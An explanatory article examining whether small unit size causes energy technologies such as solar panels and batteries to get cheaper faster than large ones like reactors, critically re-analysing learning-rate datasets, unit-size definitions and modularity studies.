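# Does small unit size make technologies get cheaper faster? Measurement, causation and use in AI forecasts

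## What is claimed about small technologies and falling costs?

A technology's unit size is the capacity or cost of one separately made and installed item, such as a solar panel, a battery or a nuclear reactor. Costs have tended to fall faster for energy technologies with small units, such as solar panels, batteries and household appliances, than for those with large units, such as dams and nuclear plants. Several groups of researchers have proposed that small unit size partly causes this faster fall, and some have advised governments and companies to favour small units. Their proposal contrasts with a century of engineering practice, in which engineers usually made capacity cheaper by building larger units.

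### Wright's law and the learning rate

The standard measure of cost decline comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright predicted that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe would fall in proportion to N^(−1/3), as Dahlgren recounts in *Rescaling Capital* (2014), a doctoral thesis on the economics of small industrial equipment. On that rule, each doubling of the number of airframes cuts the labour in the latest one by about 21%, whether the count goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The general form, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, is

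C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C(x) is the cost of the latest unit, C(1) is the cost of the first, and b is a constant that differs between technologies. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, and one of 0.06 gives about 4%. Energy researchers usually count cumulative megawatts instead of items and track the cost per megawatt.

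Small differences in the learning rate compound with each doubling of capacity. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, imagine a technology that grows from 1 megawatt of installed capacity to 1 terawatt, a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. At a learning rate of 4%, the last megawatt costs 44% as much as the first (0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 20%, it costs a little over 1% as much. If both start at the same cost, a new megawatt of the technology with the 4% rate therefore ends up costing 38 times as much, and the first terawatt costs 25 times as much in total.

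A learning curve records that cost fell as cumulative production grew, but it does not show that learning caused the fall. Practice, research, cheaper materials, larger factories and larger units may each have contributed. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the machines that split water to make hydrogen, notes that researchers do not observe learning effects in every technology, and that the learning rate of a new technology is either impossible to measure or very uncertain. Sweerts and colleagues want data spanning several doublings, and ideally a hundredfold growth in capacity, before they trust an estimate. Planners sometimes need projections before such data exist. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's formula to project the cost of magnets and lasers for fusion plants, although the industry has no commercial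 record to fit. Unit size is therefore of practical interest, because a designer knows it before the first sale.

### Granular and lumpy technologies

Most of this literature now uses the terms "granular" and "lumpy" as defined in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020). Granular technologies have small units with a low cost per unit, and they expand by replication. Lumpy technologies have large, expensive, indivisible units, and they tend to expand through increases in unit size. Solar panels and nuclear reactors illustrate the difference well because both generate electricity. A typical panel has a capacity of about 400 watts and a large reactor about 1,000 megawatts, so one reactor has the rated capacity of about 2.5 million panels. The reactor produces several times as much electricity as those panels, since they depend on the sun.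 Wilson and colleagues treat granular and lumpy as ends of a continuum, and a wind turbine, at a few megawatts, falls in between.

Their definition also includes modularity, the degree to which a thing is built from repeated, largely independent parts. Small technologies are often modular, but size and modularity are different properties. A warehouse-sized grid battery is highly modular because it contains many thousands of identical cells. A car engine is much smaller, but most of its parts differ from one another.

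### The rule that bigger is cheaper

Engineers have long estimated the cost of process equipment with a power law, called the "two-thirds rule" or the "0.7 rule", in which a unit's cost is proportional to its capacity raised to an exponent between about 0.6 and 0.8. At an exponent of 0.7, doubling the size of a unit raises its cost by 62%, so each megawatt becomes 19% cheaper. These savings are called economies of unit scale. They arise partly because planning, design and control equipment cost much the same for a large plant as for a small one. Textbooks often add a geometrical argument, that the material in a tank grows with its surface while its capacity grows with its volume. Dahlgren rejects this argument because a larger vessel at the same pressure needs thicker walls, so the material also grows with the volume. A structure that must carry its own weight needs still more material, as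 the disproportionately thick bones of an elephant illustrate.

However, Dahlgren accepts the rule as an observation, and the historical evidence for it is substantial. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of American coal power in which larger plants account for almost three quarters of the cost reductions between 1908 and 1970.

Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013), in *Small Modular Infrastructure*, argued that making many small units could now compete with making big ones. The thesis compares two ways to get N times the capacity of a reference unit. A company can build one unit N times as large, and the cost rises as N to the power 0.6 to 0.8. Or it can build N copies, each cheaper than the last by Wright's law, and the total cost rises roughly as N^(1−b). At a learning rate of 20%, about the average Dahlgren found for small technologies, that exponent is 0.68, so cost rises with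 capacity at nearly the same rate either way.

The two exponents are tied, but the formula for copies also has a constant of about 1.5 in front, so the actual costs may differ. The tie also depends heavily on the 20% learning rate. At a learning rate of 10%, the exponent for copies becomes 0.85, and the single large unit is cheaper by a margin that widens with N. Dahlgren and colleagues favour small units for other reasons. In the American electricity sector, they found that the main operating advantage of large units was lower labour cost, an advantage that cheap automation could remove. Small units also give an owner more freedom over where to build, when to add capacity and when to stop.

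The thesis repeats a comparison made by Klaus Lackner, another of the article's authors. A car engine and a thermal power plant both turn fuel into mechanical work, at comparable efficiency under ideal conditions, yet the engine costs about $10 per kilowatt and the plant about $1,000. The comparison is suggestive, but it overstates the engine's advantage because an engine runs for a few thousand hours over its life, while a power plant runs for decades.

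### Why small units might learn faster

The most familiar argument is that small units give producers more practice. The money that pays for one reactor pays for millions of panels, and each panel is another chance to notice a fault or cut a cost. Repetition alone does not raise the learning rate, though, because under Wright's law that rate is the fraction by which costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production. If the size of each unit stays fixed, growing from 1,000 megawatts to a million takes ten doublings for both panels and reactors. If every doubling in the number of units cut costs by the same fraction, the two technologies would show the same learning rate. Repetition alone just gives small units more doublings early on. Panel makers have produced 2,500 panels, and been through eleven doublings, by the time they reach their first megawatt. Small units would have a higher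 learning rate only if producers learned more from each doubling, and the other proposed mechanisms are reasons why they might.

One proposed explanation is how quickly designs change. A factory that ships panels every day can introduce a better material or process gradually and see the result soon. A large plant takes years to plan and build, and its owners then need decades of operation to recover their investment. Dahlgren adds that companies can lose what they have learned during the long gaps between large projects, as experienced staff leave. Small technologies also tend to have shorter working lives, as Wilson and colleagues found, so replacements bring newer designs into use sooner.

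Factory production is another proposed reason, because managers can keep adjusting the process under controlled conditions. Dhakal, Minx and colleagues, in *Emissions trends and drivers*, a chapter of the 2022 report on mitigation by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), observe that with small technologies much of the most advanced engineering is in the production equipment rather than the product. Builders of large plants work mainly on site and must make thousands to millions of parts function together. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that larger factories account for more than a third of the fall in solar module costs from 2001 to 2012. Some of the cost reduction attributed to small units on the basis of learning rates therefore comes from economies of scale in the factories that make them.

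Failures also cost less when units are small. A manufacturer can scrap a bad panel design after a short run and lose only a modest sum, which makes it easier to try unusual designs. When one unit among thousands breaks, the owner loses a small fraction of output, whereas the failure of a single large unit can stop all of it. Dahlgren infers that small units don't each need to be as reliable, and that their makers can save on quality control.

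These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them in this literature is mostly argument and example. They are also not strictly about size. Airliners are very expensive units built in factories, while fitting solar panels to a roof is a small job done on site, one house at a time. If factory production causes most of the fall in costs, small size matters only to the extent that it makes factory production possible.

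### Who relies on the claim

Based on this pattern, Wilson and colleagues recommend in *Science* that governments, firms and investors include granularity among their criteria when they fund research, target support and design climate strategies. They list faster learning as one of several advantages, along with quicker adoption, lower investment risk and more jobs. A statement from IIASA (2020), the Austrian research institute where several of them worked, is blunter and quotes Wilson on directing money "away from the few big and towards the many small". Both documents limit the advice, because long-haul aircraft, steelworks and cement plants have no small equivalent that does the same job.

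The IPCC made the claim twice in its 2022 report. Dhakal and colleagues state with medium confidence that smaller units tend to go with faster learning. They call unit size the factor with the strongest and most robust results, although it accounts for only 22% and 33% of the variation in learning rates in the two studies they cite. They add that small size does not make rapid change inevitable and that supportive policy and complementary technologies matter too. In a chart caption in the fifth chapter, on demand for energy and services, the IPCC states less cautiously that learning from small granular technologies "outperforms" learning from larger supply-side ones.

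That chart and the one in Dhakal and colleagues' chapter plot the same 41 technologies from Sweerts and colleagues' dataset, so one adds no evidence to the other. Sweerts and colleagues wrote only that unit size "might be related" to cost reductions, and said that researchers had to resolve several problems of comparison before drawing reliable conclusions.

### Prediction and causation

Whether the claim is good enough depends on how it is used. An analyst estimating the learning rate of a new kind of battery needs a correlation that will hold for the next technology as it held for past ones, whether small size causes fast learning or just tends to accompany whatever does. For forecasters of artificial intelligence, unit size is one proposed way to judge whether AI will improve like computing or like physical plant. The choice matters because a modest difference in learning rate, compounded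 over many doublings of cumulative production, becomes a very large difference in cost.

An engineer who proposes to shrink a reactor to cut costs needs evidence that small size causes faster learning, not just that the two are correlated. Under the 0.7 rule, replacing one 1,000-megawatt reactor with twenty 50-megawatt units makes each megawatt cost about two and a half times as much. If shrinking the unit does raise the learning rate, from the 11% average that Dahlgren found for large technologies to the roughly 20% for small ones, the small design still needs nearly eight further doublings of cumulative capacity, or growth of more than 200-fold, to match the cost of a large design that grows equally fast. If small size only happens to accompany fast learning, perhaps because small products are more often simple or borrow more from the electronics industry, the small design never catches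 up and the lost economies of unit scale are not recovered.

Public funding can rest on the claim that small unit size predicts faster cost declines or on the claim that it causes them. A government choosing between existing solar panels and reactors can treat size as a predictor, provided that its purchases bring costs down, which is a separate causal question about Wright's law. If it instead pays engineers to make a large-unit technology smaller, in the hope that costs will then fall as they have for solar panels, it is assuming that size is the cause.

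## How strong is the correlation between unit size and learning rate?

Two groups of researchers published measurements of the correlation in April 2020, and both found higher learning rates among technologies with smaller units. Small units are therefore a favourable sign, but both studies show wide scatter around the trend, so a forecaster's estimate for any single technology is very uncertain.

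### Forty-one energy technologies

Sweerts and colleagues took learning rates from peer-reviewed studies and sorted the technologies into demand, storage and supply. Demand technologies use energy, and include home appliances, vehicles and heating equipment. Storage covers batteries, pumped hydropower, fuel cells and electrolysers (which split water to make hydrogen). Supply covers renewable, nuclear and fossil-fuelled power plants. The plus-or-minus figures below are 95% confidence intervals for the mean.

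| Category | Technologies | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 18 | 6% | 39% | 20% ± 5 | 20% |
| Storage | 11 | −2% | 30% | 14% ± 5 | 15% |
| Supply | 12 | 3% | 23% | 10% ± 4 | 12% |
| All | 41 | −2% | 39% | 16% ± 3 | 14% |

They then estimated the capacity of one typical unit of each technology and fitted a line to the 41 points, with unit size on a logarithmic scale. The slope and the values they report along the line correspond to roughly

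learning rate (in %) = 14 − 0.68 × ln(unit size in megawatts)

A tenfold increase in unit size goes with a learning rate about 1.5 percentage points lower. The fitted line falls from 17% at 10 kilowatts to 11% at 100 megawatts, and it accounts for 22% of the variation in learning rates (R-squared = 0.22).

If size and learning rate were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear in only about one sample in 500. The slope is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.5 points per tenfold change in size. Both calculations treat the 41 technologies as independent cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because several are kinds of battery or household appliance that share materials, suppliers and factories.

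The technologies with the highest and lowest learning rates fit the trend well. Ten have rates above 20%, and eight of those are demand technologies. The other two are lithium-ion batteries for electronic devices, at 30%, and solar panels, at 23%, both much smaller than most other technologies in their categories. The lowest rates belong to the two technologies with the largest units, ordinary hydropower at 1% and pumped hydropower at −2%. The negative rate means that the cost of pumped hydropower rose slightly with each doubling of capacity.

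The 1% learning rate for hydropower conflicts with the table, where the lowest rate for any supply technology is 3%. Either one figure is wrong or Sweerts and colleagues counted hydropower in another category. The discrepancy matters little, because changing one of the 41 learning rates by two percentage points changes the slope by only about 0.03 percentage points per tenfold change in size.

### A second dataset

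Wilson and colleagues plotted learning rates against unit size in two ways and found an R-squared of 0.33 in both. The first plot uses conventional learning rates, calculated from cost and cumulative capacity, and its size axis runs from a milliwatt to 1,000 megawatts. The second uses de-scaled rates, which are calculated from doublings in the number of units and exclude the savings from making each unit larger. Its size axis starts at 100 watts. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship, is 0.00072 for the conventional rates and 0.025 for the de-scaled rates.

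With the same R-squared, a higher p-value means a smaller sample. Working backwards from the two figures gives about 31 technologies in the first plot and about 15 in the second. Standard approximations then give the uncertainty in each R-squared:

| Data | Technologies | R-squared | 95% interval for R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweerts and colleagues, conventional rates | 41 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.46 |
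| Wilson and colleagues, conventional rates | about 31 | 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.60 |
| Wilson and colleagues, de-scaled rates | about 15 | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.70 |

The intervals overlap so much that the difference between 0.22 and 0.33 is not meaningful. The identical 0.33 also doesn't show that de-scaling leaves the relationship intact, since with 15 technologies the true figure could be close to zero or more than twice as high. The two studies are also unlikely to be independent. Few energy technologies have cost records long enough to estimate a learning rate, so the samples probably share many cases.

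The correlation between unit size and learning rate is one of the weaker ones that Wilson and colleagues report. Unit cost, which they use interchangeably with unit size, explains 80% of the variation in how long technologies last and 77% of the variation in how many parts they contain. They attribute the weaker correlations partly to the variety of technologies and settings in their samples, and acknowledge that plotting two variables leaves out other influences. In both of their plots, nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation (equipment that removes sulphur from power-station exhaust) have the lowest learning rates, well below zero.

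### What unit size tells a forecaster

Sweerts and colleagues collected learning rates for 41 energy technologies, with a mean of 16%. That mean is the best guess for a new energy technology whose size is unknown. Its confidence interval is plus or minus 3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.5 points among the technologies (3 divided by 2.02, times the square root of 41). If the scatter is roughly normal, about 95% of technologies should fall within 19 points of the mean.

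Once the forecaster knows the unit size, the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.22), or 0.88, of its previous value, which is about 8.4 points. The 95% range narrows from plus or minus 19 points to plus or minus 17. The forecast for a 10-kilowatt device is 17%, with a range from 0% to 34%, and the forecast for a 100-megawatt plant is 11%, with a range from −6% to 28%.

Sweerts and colleagues emphasise how far apart those two central forecasts end up. After 20 doublings of capacity, a learning rate of 11% leaves the final cost four times as high as a rate of 17% does, and the total investment more than three times as high. The arithmetic is correct, but the scatter around the forecasts compounds in the same way. About two-thirds of 10-kilowatt technologies should have learning rates between 8.6% and 25.4%. After 20 doublings, cost falls to 17% of its starting value at the lower rate and to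 0.3% at the higher rate. The gap between these two technologies of the same unit size is nearly 60 times, while the average gap between small and large technologies is four times.

Unit size is somewhat more useful for ranking technologies than for predicting their costs. With the same scatter, a technology whose units are a tenth the size of another's has about a 55% chance of having the higher learning rate. The chance is about 69% when its units are 10,000 times smaller, and 78% when they are a million times smaller, which is roughly the difference between a solar panel and a large reactor. A government or fund that backs many technologies can rely on the correlation more, because much of the scatter averages out. The probability that twenty technologies with 10-kilowatt units would have a higher average learning rate than twenty with 100-megawatt units is well above 90%, if the new technologies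 resemble the ones in the dataset.

### Appliances and power plants

A negative correlation between unit size and learning rate across all 41 technologies could arise even if size made no difference within any category, because home appliances are small and have high learning rates, while power plants are large and have low ones. By a rough estimate, differences between the category means account for about a fifth of the variation in learning rates, almost exactly the same share as unit size. A forecaster who knows only whether a technology uses, stores or supplies energy can therefore predict its learning rate about as well as one who knows only its capacity in megawatts.

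Size may still matter, because category and size carry much of the same information. Sweerts and colleagues tested this directly by fitting a separate line within each category, and they cite the results as a reason to question comparisons across categories. But these separate fits could easily miss a slope that exists. In a group of 11 or 12 technologies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and the correlation across all 41 is only 0.47.

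The extreme cases give some support to a trend within both storage and supply. Batteries in electronic devices had a much higher learning rate than pumped hydropower, and solar panels had a much higher rate than dams. But among demand technologies, central air conditioners had the highest rate, 39%, and they are larger than most home appliances.

*The experience curve theory and its application in the field of electricity* (Samadi, 2018) provides more evidence on the supply category. Samadi reviewed 67 studies covering eight types of power technology and found that learning rates were generally much higher for small-scale technologies, particularly solar panels and onshore wind, than for larger ones such as nuclear power and offshore wind. He reports that researchers attribute the difference mainly to the standardisation that factory production allows.

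The review supports the idea that technologies with smaller units tend to have higher learning rates, though the pattern is clearest at the extremes. Most estimates of the learning rate are between 15% and 25% for solar panels and between 0% and 3% for offshore wind. The order is less regular in the middle. Studies of coal plants, whose units are typically hundreds of megawatts, give rates of 6% to 12%. For onshore wind turbines of a few megawatts, older studies that used global capacity gave 10% to 19%, but three studies with more recent data gave 2% to 8%.

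The difference in learning rates between onshore and offshore wind is hard to explain by unit size. Their turbines differ in capacity by much less than a factor of ten, which corresponds to a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points in learning rate on the fitted line. Samadi found a larger gap between most of the published rates and pointed to other causes for the poor offshore record, including more expensive steel and copper, a shortage of suppliers, and sites in deeper water further from shore.

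### How reliable are the learning rates?

The learning rates in the dataset are estimates, and often poor ones. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021) concluded in their review of learning models, *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, that the uncertainty in a learning rate is often as large as the rate itself. One estimate they report for electrolysers is 18%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. Sweerts and colleagues used a single rate for each technology. Where the literature offered several, they took either the mean or the one that covered the longest period, and they left the confidence intervals out of the fit. A rate based on decades of consistent data therefore has the same weight in the fit as one based on a few scattered projects.

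If the errors in the published learning rates are random, they make the correlation with unit size look somewhat weaker than it is. If published rates typically differ from the true ones by 5 percentage points, errors would produce more than a quarter of the variance in the dataset, and unit size would explain about 30% of the variance in the true rates instead of 22%. The 95% range for a technology's true learning rate would narrow from plus or minus 17 percentage points to about 13, which is still very wide for a forecast.

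The choice of which rates to use can also change the slope of the line, as it does for nuclear power. Samadi found three studies that estimated an industry-wide learning rate for reactors. The rate was 22% for American reactors built between 1960 and 1973, −49% for American reactors completed between 1971 and 1978, and −17% for French reactors built between 1978 and 2002. A rate of −49% means that costs rose by about half with each doubling of capacity. The study that reported it attributed the increase to safety rules that tightened as the number of reactors grew.

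The two 2020 datasets disagree about whether nuclear power's learning rate is positive or negative. In the plots by Wilson and colleagues, it is well below zero and among the lowest. In the dataset of Sweerts and colleagues, it must be positive, because they place only hydropower, at 1%, and pumped hydropower, at −2%, at the bottom. Reactors are at the far end of the size axis, where a single point affects the slope most. If their learning rate in the 41-technology dataset were 5%, replacing it with the French figure would steepen the slope by roughly a fifth, and replacing it with the −49% estimate would steepen it by nearly half.

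Averaging can also produce a rate that doesn't match any actual period. For gas-fired plants that combine a gas turbine with a steam turbine, Samadi cites a learning rate of −13% from 1981 to 1991 and one of 25% from 1991 to 1997. Their mean is 6%, although costs rose in the first period and fell steeply in the second. Published rates sometimes measure different kinds of cost. A wind turbine with a taller tower or longer blades may cost more per megawatt and still produce cheaper electricity, so studies of generation costs tend to find higher learning rates for wind than studies of turbine prices do.

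These problems are worse for large technologies. Wright's law fits solar panel prices closely. In Samadi's data, cumulative capacity accounts for 93% of the variation in those prices from 1975 to 2015, compared with 33% of the variation in the cost of American wind projects from 1983 to 2015. Samadi doubts that the law is useful for explaining past nuclear power costs or projecting future ones. The line relating unit size to learning rate is therefore based partly, at the large end, on learning rates for technologies that do not follow a learning curve.

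A technology's learning rate can also change as it matures. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared learning rates within the same technology and region at different stages of growth. In 35 of 49 cases, the rate was higher after growth began to accelerate than during the earlier, formative stage. If a dataset mixes young and mature technologies, some of the differences that appear to come from size may therefore come from maturity. Sweerts and colleagues list differing maturity among their caveats, along with differences in method and uncertainty about what caused the costs to fall. They found little or no relationship between learning rate and cumulative installed capacity, which is mildly reassuring, but total capacity is a crude guide to maturity when one technology serves a much larger market than another.

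### Later use of the results

Some later accounts rely on the 2020 results without measuring learning again. *Building back better* (Wilson, De Stercke and Zimm, 2023) lists faster learning among the benefits of granular technologies, citing the two 2020 papers. Its own analysis covers the unit costs of technologies in 93 government recovery programmes, so it does not retest the correlation.

A University of Amsterdam statement about the 41-technology study described unit size as inversely proportional to cost reduction, a much stronger relationship than the study found. If the learning rate were inversely proportional to unit size, a unit one-tenth the size would have ten times the learning rate, but on the fitted line its rate is only 1.5 percentage points higher. In the same statement, Remko Detz, a co-author of the study, suggested building large electrolyser plants from many small units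 instead of starting with units of several megawatts. On the fitted line, going from 5 megawatts to 5 kilowatts corresponds to a learning rate about 4.5 percentage points higher, roughly half the standard deviation among technologies of the same size.

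## What counts as one unit, and how is its size measured?

To plot learning rates against unit size, a researcher has to give each technology a single number for its size. For solar power, the unit could be a cell, a panel of cells, an array of panels, or a solar farm made up of arrays, with about 15 million times the capacity of one cell. The researcher must also choose whether to measure size in megawatts or dollars, and which year's size to use if the units have grown or shrunk.

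### Cells, panels and farms

For facilities that contain several similar units, Sweerts and colleagues used the capacity of "a typical individual generation chain", which for coal power means one boiler with its turbine and generator, however many stand on the site. For the largest technologies, it makes little difference whether one generating unit or the whole site counts as the unit. Treating a station with four reactors as one unit instead of four lowers the learning rate their fitted line predicts by about 0.9 percentage points. For wind, treating a 300-megawatt farm as the unit instead of a 3-megawatt turbine lowers it by about 3 points.

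The range for solar is much wider. More than half of recent quotes to American homeowners are for panels rated at 430 to 440 watts or 450 to 460 watts (PV Tech, *US residential solar enters post-incentive era after ITC expiry surge*). The median home array installed in the United States in 2024 was 7.2 kilowatts (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage*, 2025). *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) counted 248 new solar farms in 2024 with a combined capacity of 30 gigawatts, an average of about 120 megawatts. The cell figure below assumes 54 cells per panel.

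| Unit | Typical capacity | Learning rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | 8 watts | 22% |
| Panel | 440 watts | 19% |
| Home array | 7.2 kilowatts | 17% |
| Solar farm | 120 megawatts | 11% |

Solar panels have a learning rate of 23% in the dataset. Solar power fits the trend almost perfectly if the unit is a cell, but it is a large exception if the unit is a farm. Forecasting from the farm instead of the panel would make the expected cost after 20 doublings of capacity more than seven times as high.

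The rule about generation chains does not settle whether a unit of solar power is a panel or an array. A coal unit's chain ends in alternating current, ready for the grid, but a solar panel produces direct current, which an inverter must convert. In some homes one inverter serves the whole array, so the complete chain is the array. In others each panel has its own small inverter, so the complete chain is a single panel. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that 87% of home systems installed in 2024 had electronics on each panel, but this figure combines small inverters with devices that still depend on a shared inverter.

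Sweerts and colleagues describe solar panels as substantially smaller than the other supply technologies, so they must have chosen a small unit for solar. That is reasonable, because the 23% learning rate is for panels, which factories make one at a time. But entering solar as a 120-megawatt farm instead would, by a rough calculation, make the slope across all 41 technologies about a tenth shallower and reduce the R-squared from 0.22 to about 0.18.

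Size and cost should at least describe the same object, whether that is a solar panel, a rooftop system or a solar farm. Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, calculated a conventional learning rate of 23% for solar panels worldwide and 18% for complete rooftop systems in the United States, which fits the trend of lower rates for larger units. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, found a higher rate, 27%, for solar farms, which are larger still. The three estimates cover different periods and places, so they don't show whether learning is faster or slower for larger objects.

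Pratama and colleagues report that panels account for only 18% to 50% of the cost of a solar project, with the rest going on items such as wiring, installation and site infrastructure. *The structure of technological learning* describes electrolysers as similarly combining fairly standard factory-made cores with costs specific to each project, and suggests that small modular reactors will do the same. Projected costs for such technologies depend on whether the analyst applies one learning rate to the whole installation or separate rates to its components.

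In their 2023 study of government recovery programmes, Wilson and colleagues define a unit more explicitly, as the smallest indivisible version of a technology that performs its function and that someone can buy as a discrete investment. They therefore count wind turbines instead of wind farms, and insulation panels instead of buildings. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this definition, and in practice they used the funding programmes as a guide. The unit was an electric car costing tens of thousands of pounds if a government subsidised drivers, but a production line costing tens of millions if it subsidised manufacturers. They also put the unit cost of "solar panels" at thousands to tens of thousands of pounds, which is the price of a rooftop array.

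### Megawatts, dollars or parts

In their *Science* article, Wilson and colleagues use capacity and cost interchangeably as measures of granularity because the two correlate strongly. They fitted separate lines for technologies that use energy and technologies that supply it, with R-squared values of 0.84 and 0.97. The p-values imply about 15 technologies in each group.

These correlations are high, but the scales are logarithmic and cover many orders of magnitude, so individual technologies can still lie far from the fitted lines. If unit costs in the group with the looser fit, where R-squared is 0.84, have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a technology's actual cost typically differs from the fitted value by a factor of about six. Fitting a separate line to each group also hides differences between the groups. In Lackner's comparison, a car engine costs about a hundredth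 as much per kilowatt as a power plant, so the engine is a much smaller unit when measured by cost than its capacity suggests.

The substitution matters here because Wilson and colleagues plotted learning rates only against megawatts, although they used dollars for most of their other comparisons, including lifetime, number of parts and speed of adoption. Their results don't safely imply that technologies with cheaper units also have higher learning rates, because the correlations of megawatts with cost and with learning rates don't determine how closely those two are related. If size in megawatts explains 33% of the variation in learning rates and 84% of the variation in cost across the same technologies, cost could explain anything from about 4% to 73% of the variation in learning rates.

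A more serious problem with measuring size in dollars is that learning changes a unit's cost. Healey's figures imply that a typical solar panel in the mid-1970s had a capacity of 31 watts and cost about $1,900 in 2004 dollars. By 2001, a typical panel had a capacity of 127 watts and cost about $490, also in 2004 dollars. Panels had therefore become about four times as large measured in watts, but about a quarter as large measured in dollars.

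A researcher who measures unit size by recent prices will therefore tend to find that technologies with high learning rates have cheap units, whatever those units cost at the start. Over 20 doublings of cumulative production, the price of a unit of fixed capacity falls to about 1% of its starting level at a learning rate of 20%, but only to about 44% at a learning rate of 4%. Using launch prices would avoid this problem, though early prices are often hard to find.

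Megawatts are a good measure of size for power plants, where buyers want capacity, but not for many other products. A refrigerator's wattage measures the power it consumes, so halving its electricity use would halve its size on this scale, even if it held as much food as before. An insulation panel neither generates nor consumes power, so its capacity is zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Any substitute based on the heat it saves would depend on the building and the weather. For a computer chip, wattage measures the heat it gives off. A data-centre processor can draw about as much power as a toaster and cost a thousand times as much, excluding the cost of the factory that made it.

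In Sweerts and colleagues' data, many of the smallest technologies are home appliances and other products whose size in megawatts is the power they consume, while the largest are mainly plants whose size in megawatts is their output.

A third way to measure size is to count parts, which is more closely related to one proposed reason for slow learning, the difficulty of making many components work together. Part counts also differ widely between technologies, and Wilson and colleagues' counts for technologies that use energy range over several orders of magnitude. But counting parts also requires choosing a level at which to count. A company that assembles computers would count a chip as one part, while the chip's designer would count billions of transistors. A simple total also treats repetition as complexity. A solar farm may contain more parts than a gas turbine, but most of them are copies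 of a few designs that an engineer has to understand only once.

### Units that grow or shrink

A technology's unit size may change over time, even after we have chosen the level and the measure of size. Healey assembled records of average unit size for a range of energy technologies. The last two columns of the table below show where the first and last sizes fall on Sweerts and colleagues' fitted line.

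| Technology | Period | First size | Last size | Rate at first size | Rate at last size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal units | 1913–2000 | 14.5 MW | 467 MW | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Danish wind turbines | 1981–2000 | 0.04 MW | 0.79 MW | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Swiss heat pumps | 1983–2008 | 18.8 kW | 9.3 kW | 16.7% | 17.2% |

The fitted rate changes by at most 2.4 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of about 8.4 points among technologies of the same size. Growth in unit size therefore moves a technology along the fitted line much less than the choice of whether to count a solar panel or a solar farm as one unit. Unit growth has a larger effect on the learning rate itself, because bigger units are usually cheaper per megawatt.

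Averaging does not give an obvious answer, because the result depends on the scale used. The midpoint between the first and last coal units is 241 megawatts on an ordinary scale and 82 megawatts on a logarithmic one. Coal units also grew unevenly, and Healey describes an early stage of small units, a long period of rapid growth, a levelling off, a decline and then renewed growth. He relates the decline to weak demand for new capacity in the late 1970s and to performance problems with "supercritical" units, a high-pressure design that was most economical at large sizes. His chart for coal shows three measures of size (the average of all existing units, the average of new ones, and the largest yet built), which diverge when sizes change quickly.

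Solar panels are another awkward case. Pratama and colleagues assume a constant 300 watts per panel, while Healey's estimates show a fourfold increase between 1976 and 2001. Those estimates are approximate because Healey inferred them from records of panel area, but panels have clearly grown, since today's are around 440 watts. Solar farms have grown faster. Seel and colleagues report that the average American project became five times as large in eight years, which corresponds to a drop of about one point on the fitted line.

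For a forecaster, the appropriate size is the one known when the forecast is made. A Danish engineer looking at a 40-kilowatt turbine in 1981 could not have known that the typical turbine would be twenty times as large by 2000. Later sizes are also partly a result of how the technology developed. Early Swiss heat pumps were too large for most homes and sold mainly to office buildings, and smaller models opened up the residential market. A dataset that records the small size that came with this success uses information from after the period the forecaster wants to predict.

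### Small is not the same as modular

Wilson and colleagues include modularity in their definition of granularity, but measure only capacity in their learning plots. Modularity may matter more than capacity in some cases. They also found that, in a set of 350 electricity projects, the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with project size for hydropower, nuclear and thermal plants, but to fall with size for solar and wind farms. They attribute the difference to standardised, modular units, which keep risk low even in large projects.

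Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, tested the role of modularity in a much larger dataset, which covers 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They define a modular native as a basic building block that is modular from its conception, such as a solar cell, a shipping container or a Lego brick. They classified four project types (solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines) as modular natives and the remaining 19 as "other". For each project, they divided the actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, after removing inflation.

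The average overrun was 12% for the modular natives and 54% for the rest. About 8% of the modular natives exceeded their budgets by more than 50%, compared with 19% of the others. For the projects that ran over budget, the researchers also fitted a distribution to the size of the overruns in each group. Its theoretical average was finite for the modular natives but infinite for the others, because extreme overruns were so common among them. If that fit is right, the 54% is not a stable estimate and would tend to rise as the researchers added more projects.

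The main weakness is how Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose the four types. They state that, as far as they know, nobody has devised a rigorous and generally accepted way to measure modularity, so they could not score each type and compare the scores with overruns. Instead they ranked the 23 types by average overrun, observed that the types with low overruns looked modular, and classified the four with the lowest overruns as modular natives. Those four will have a lower average overrun than the other 19 whether or not modularity has any effect.

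The strength of this evidence depends on whether the four types were chosen before or after the overruns were known. There are 8,855 ways to choose four types from 23, so someone who had never seen the overruns would be very unlikely to pick exactly these four by chance. If the choice was made after looking at the ranking, the result is not evidence against chance, and the usual tests of statistical significance do not correct for this.

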